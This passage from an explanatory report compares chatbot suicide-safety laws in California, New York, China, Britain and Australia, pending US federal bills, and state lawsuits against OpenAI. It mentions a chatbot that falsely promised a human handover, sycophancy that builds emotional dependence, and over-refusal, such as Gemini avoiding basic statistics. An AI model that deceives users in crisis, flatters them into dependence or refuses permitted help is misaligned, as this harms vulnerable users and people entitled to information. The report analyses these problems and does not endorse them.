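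An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful information. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, operators would have had to undergo regular outside audits and report how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it. Technology trade groups opposed that version. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and dropped the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, according to a later analysis for the Legislature. The bill lost some supporters because of these changes.

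### Does it cover ChatGPT?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition, since it remembers users and greeted Zane Shamblin like an old friend. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people also use ChatGPT for company and emotional support.

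The text of SB 243 favours covering ChatGPT, although a court could disagree. The best argument against coverage comes from the bill's history. One analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. But that contrast is about marketing, and lawmakers did not put a marketing test into the law's definition.

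Companies have a strong interest in how lawmakers write these definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out the products in most of the lawsuits described here.

### New York's duty to detect

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. As in California, the protocol must include a referral to crisis services. New York also requires regular reminders to users of all ages that the companion is not human.

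California's main rule concerns what the chatbot produces, so it covers a request for method information from someone who says nothing about their own feelings more clearly than New York's does. New York's main rule concerns what the user expresses, and the state's law more clearly requires companies to look for signs of danger.

Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't define an expression of self-harm or say what makes a protocol reasonable. This vagueness could eventually help users, because what counts as reasonable may depend on what companies are able to do. OpenAI has shown with its safety summaries that a company can carry warning signs from one conversation to another. That makes it harder for other large companies to argue that looking at one message at a time is a reasonable effort.

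ChatGPT has a better chance of being exempt from New York's law. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, the law exempts systems used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that most use of ChatGPT falls into these categories, even if millions of people also confide in it.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A year-long violation could therefore cost about $5.5 million.

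### China drops the human takeover

China's draft rules went further than either American law. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) proposed that a person should take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to die by suicide. Companies would have been legally required to provide this handover, which ChatGPT had falsely promised Zane, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

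The final rules, which five government agencies issued on 10 April 2026, don't require a human to take over. Under Article 13, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), if a user shows extreme emotions, the company must promptly offer comfort and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to die by suicide, the company must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

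aisafetychina (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, says the final version removed requirements that would have been difficult to meet at scale. That is plausible for the takeover, since even reviewing flagged conversations could occupy thousands of people at a company the size of OpenAI. But the final rules are stricter in one way. The draft required companies to collect emergency contacts from minors and older people when they registered, while the final Article 12 requires users in general to provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. China has therefore made compulsory something close to what OpenAI offers as an option.

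The rules also prohibit companies from catering to users excessively or encouraging emotional dependence, which would cover some sycophancy. Companies must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not provide minors with virtual partners or relatives. The rules prohibit content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide, but they don't mention method information, so a neutral comparison of methods might fall outside that ban.

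China's rules have applied since 15 July 2026, but only to services that provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't provide such interaction, and that they probably don't apply to companies based abroad. The rules could arguably cover or exclude a general assistant that talks with a distressed user for months.

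### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to naming method information. It requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide. But Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, says the Act may cover a chatbot that searches several websites or lets users share what it generates. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user may fall outside the Act.

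The child-safety duties have applied to covered services since July 2025. In February 2026, the British government said it would bring all chatbot providers under the separate duties on illegal content. That would help adults as well, but encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in England and Wales only if someone intends to encourage or assist it, and that test is hard to apply to a chatbot. A rule against giving suicide instructions to anyone at risk would address the problem more directly.

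Australia's online safety codes explicitly cover companion chatbots. Since 9 March 2026, providers have had to keep material on suicide and self-harm from children and, where the risk is high enough, check users' ages. The codes do little for an adult in crisis. The country's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 it demanded safety information from four companion app companies, including those behind Character.AI, Nomi and Chai.

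### Federal bills

The United States still has no federal law on how chatbots must respond to suicide risk. A package of children's online safety bills has advanced furthest, and the House of Representatives approved it by a wide margin on 29 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the Senate had different versions of some of the same measures.

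A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day, some of which address chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

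Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have also introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill specifically about chatbots and children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. All of them focus on children, so they would offer little to adults such as Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking.

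### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are already suing under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, bringing ten claims under consumer protection law and seeking to hold Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). OpenAI tried to keep the case out of state court, but a federal judge sent it back there in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

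Florida has since asked a court for much more than a helpline. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants OpenAI barred from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful, including by assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it.

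The states cite OpenAI's nonprofit origins, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's rating as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up as evidence of a false appearance of safety. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states seek court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, and damages.

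This approach avoids much of the dispute over causation in the Raine case, because a state claiming deception can focus on whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading. OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations could help either side. It shows that the company disclosed the problem, but a court may ask how long OpenAI had known and what it told parents before then.

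These suits could, however, encourage companies to make vaguer public statements about safety, because a company that promises less is harder to accuse of breaking its promises. The states partly address this by alleging that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks, but even an accurate warning would not make ChatGPT respond better to someone in crisis.

OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that many rival products have nothing similar. In the statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide policies. The company has a point about industry-wide policies, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind a small companion app. But its response is mostly about protections for teenagers and doesn't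 answer the allegation that OpenAI misled adults. No court has decided whether any of the nine states' claims are true.

### One conversation under the different laws

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot from September 2026 to February 2027. The company knows her age, and the chatbot plays a friend rather than a partner. Assume all three laws in the table cover the product.

| What happens | California | New York | China |
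|---|---|---|---|
| September: she does schoolwork for three hours | Reminder to take a break | Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | Reminder about the time after two hours |
| November: she says she is a burden on everyone, but doesn't mention suicide | No clear duty | Referral if this counts as an expression of suicidal ideation | Comfort and encouragement to seek help if the company detects extreme emotions |
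| December: she says she sometimes thinks about suicide | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Probably comfort and encouragement to seek help |
| January: she asks for method information without mentioning herself | Protocol should prevent the answer | No clear duty | No explicit ban on neutral information |
| February: she says she will end her life that night | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Intervention and prompt contact with a guardian |

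Only China's rules clearly require a stronger response in February than in December. California and New York require the same kind of referral whether the user mentions a passing thought of suicide or an immediate plan. None of the three jurisdictions explicitly requires the company to interpret her January question in light of what she said in December, although New York's "reasonable efforts" wording might come to be read as requiring it.

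In January, a covered service in Britain or the chatbot's provider in Australia would have to protect her from suicide instructions. Neither country's rules for children depend on the company noticing that her risk has risen or require it to call her parents. American federal law would add no specific duty at any stage. An attorney general could sue afterwards if the company had misled the public about the chatbot's safety, but that could take years.

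The company would count the December referral in its 2027 report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention and the February referral in its 2028 report. Each report would give the total number of referrals, so the office would not learn about her in particular.

If she were 25, California would not require the break reminder, and Britain's and Australia's protections for children would not apply. New York's duties would stay the same. In China, the company would probably call her emergency contact instead of a parent.

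### Objections to the laws

American free-speech law is the most serious legal obstacle to restricting what chatbots tell adults. Books may lawfully describe suicide methods, and the judge in the Garcia case did not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. A rule that singles out suicide content could therefore be hard to defend in court. A short, factual notice about a crisis line is much easier to defend. If a court strikes down one provision of SB 243, the others can survive. The states' main claim is also less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, since the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements.

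Privacy is a stronger objection to China's approach than to California's. Any duty to detect suicidal ideation requires software to examine private conversations, but large companies already do this, and SB 243 doesn't require them to tell anyone what they find. China requires companies to alert another person, who may be part of the reason the user is in danger. Its rules also require companies to protect privacy while responding to risk, but make no explicit exception for an abusive parent or partner.

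The laws may also encourage companies to refuse too much. A Californian operator could face a lawsuit for producing suicide content, while a needless refusal carries much less legal risk. In the RAND study, Gemini's answers avoided even basic statistics, which would look legally safe. Companies may go further and withdraw a product. *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026) reports that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba all announced they would remove companion chatbots from their main apps around the time China's rules took effect.

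Some regulators may welcome that result. Just Security argues that American law, which now focuses on children and suicide, should treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages. But removing a companion chatbot that someone depends on can also cause distress. California could give operators less reason to refuse by stating that a supportive conversation without method information is not prohibited suicide content. It could also require operators to report how often their chatbots wrongly turn people away.

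China's fines are the clearest example of weak enforcement. Article 30, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), caps them at 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000, even when a violation harms someone's life or health. New York could seek that much for two days of violations. But Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which threatens a large app far more than the fine does.

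California relies mainly on self-reporting and private lawsuits to enforce SB 243. Users may not know that a company's protocol failed, and some of the people it failed to protect will have died. Lawsuits can still reveal what annual reports leave out, because lawyers can demand internal records. In a case like Adam Raine's, those records could show when the company calculated its risk scores and whether anyone saw them while he was alive.
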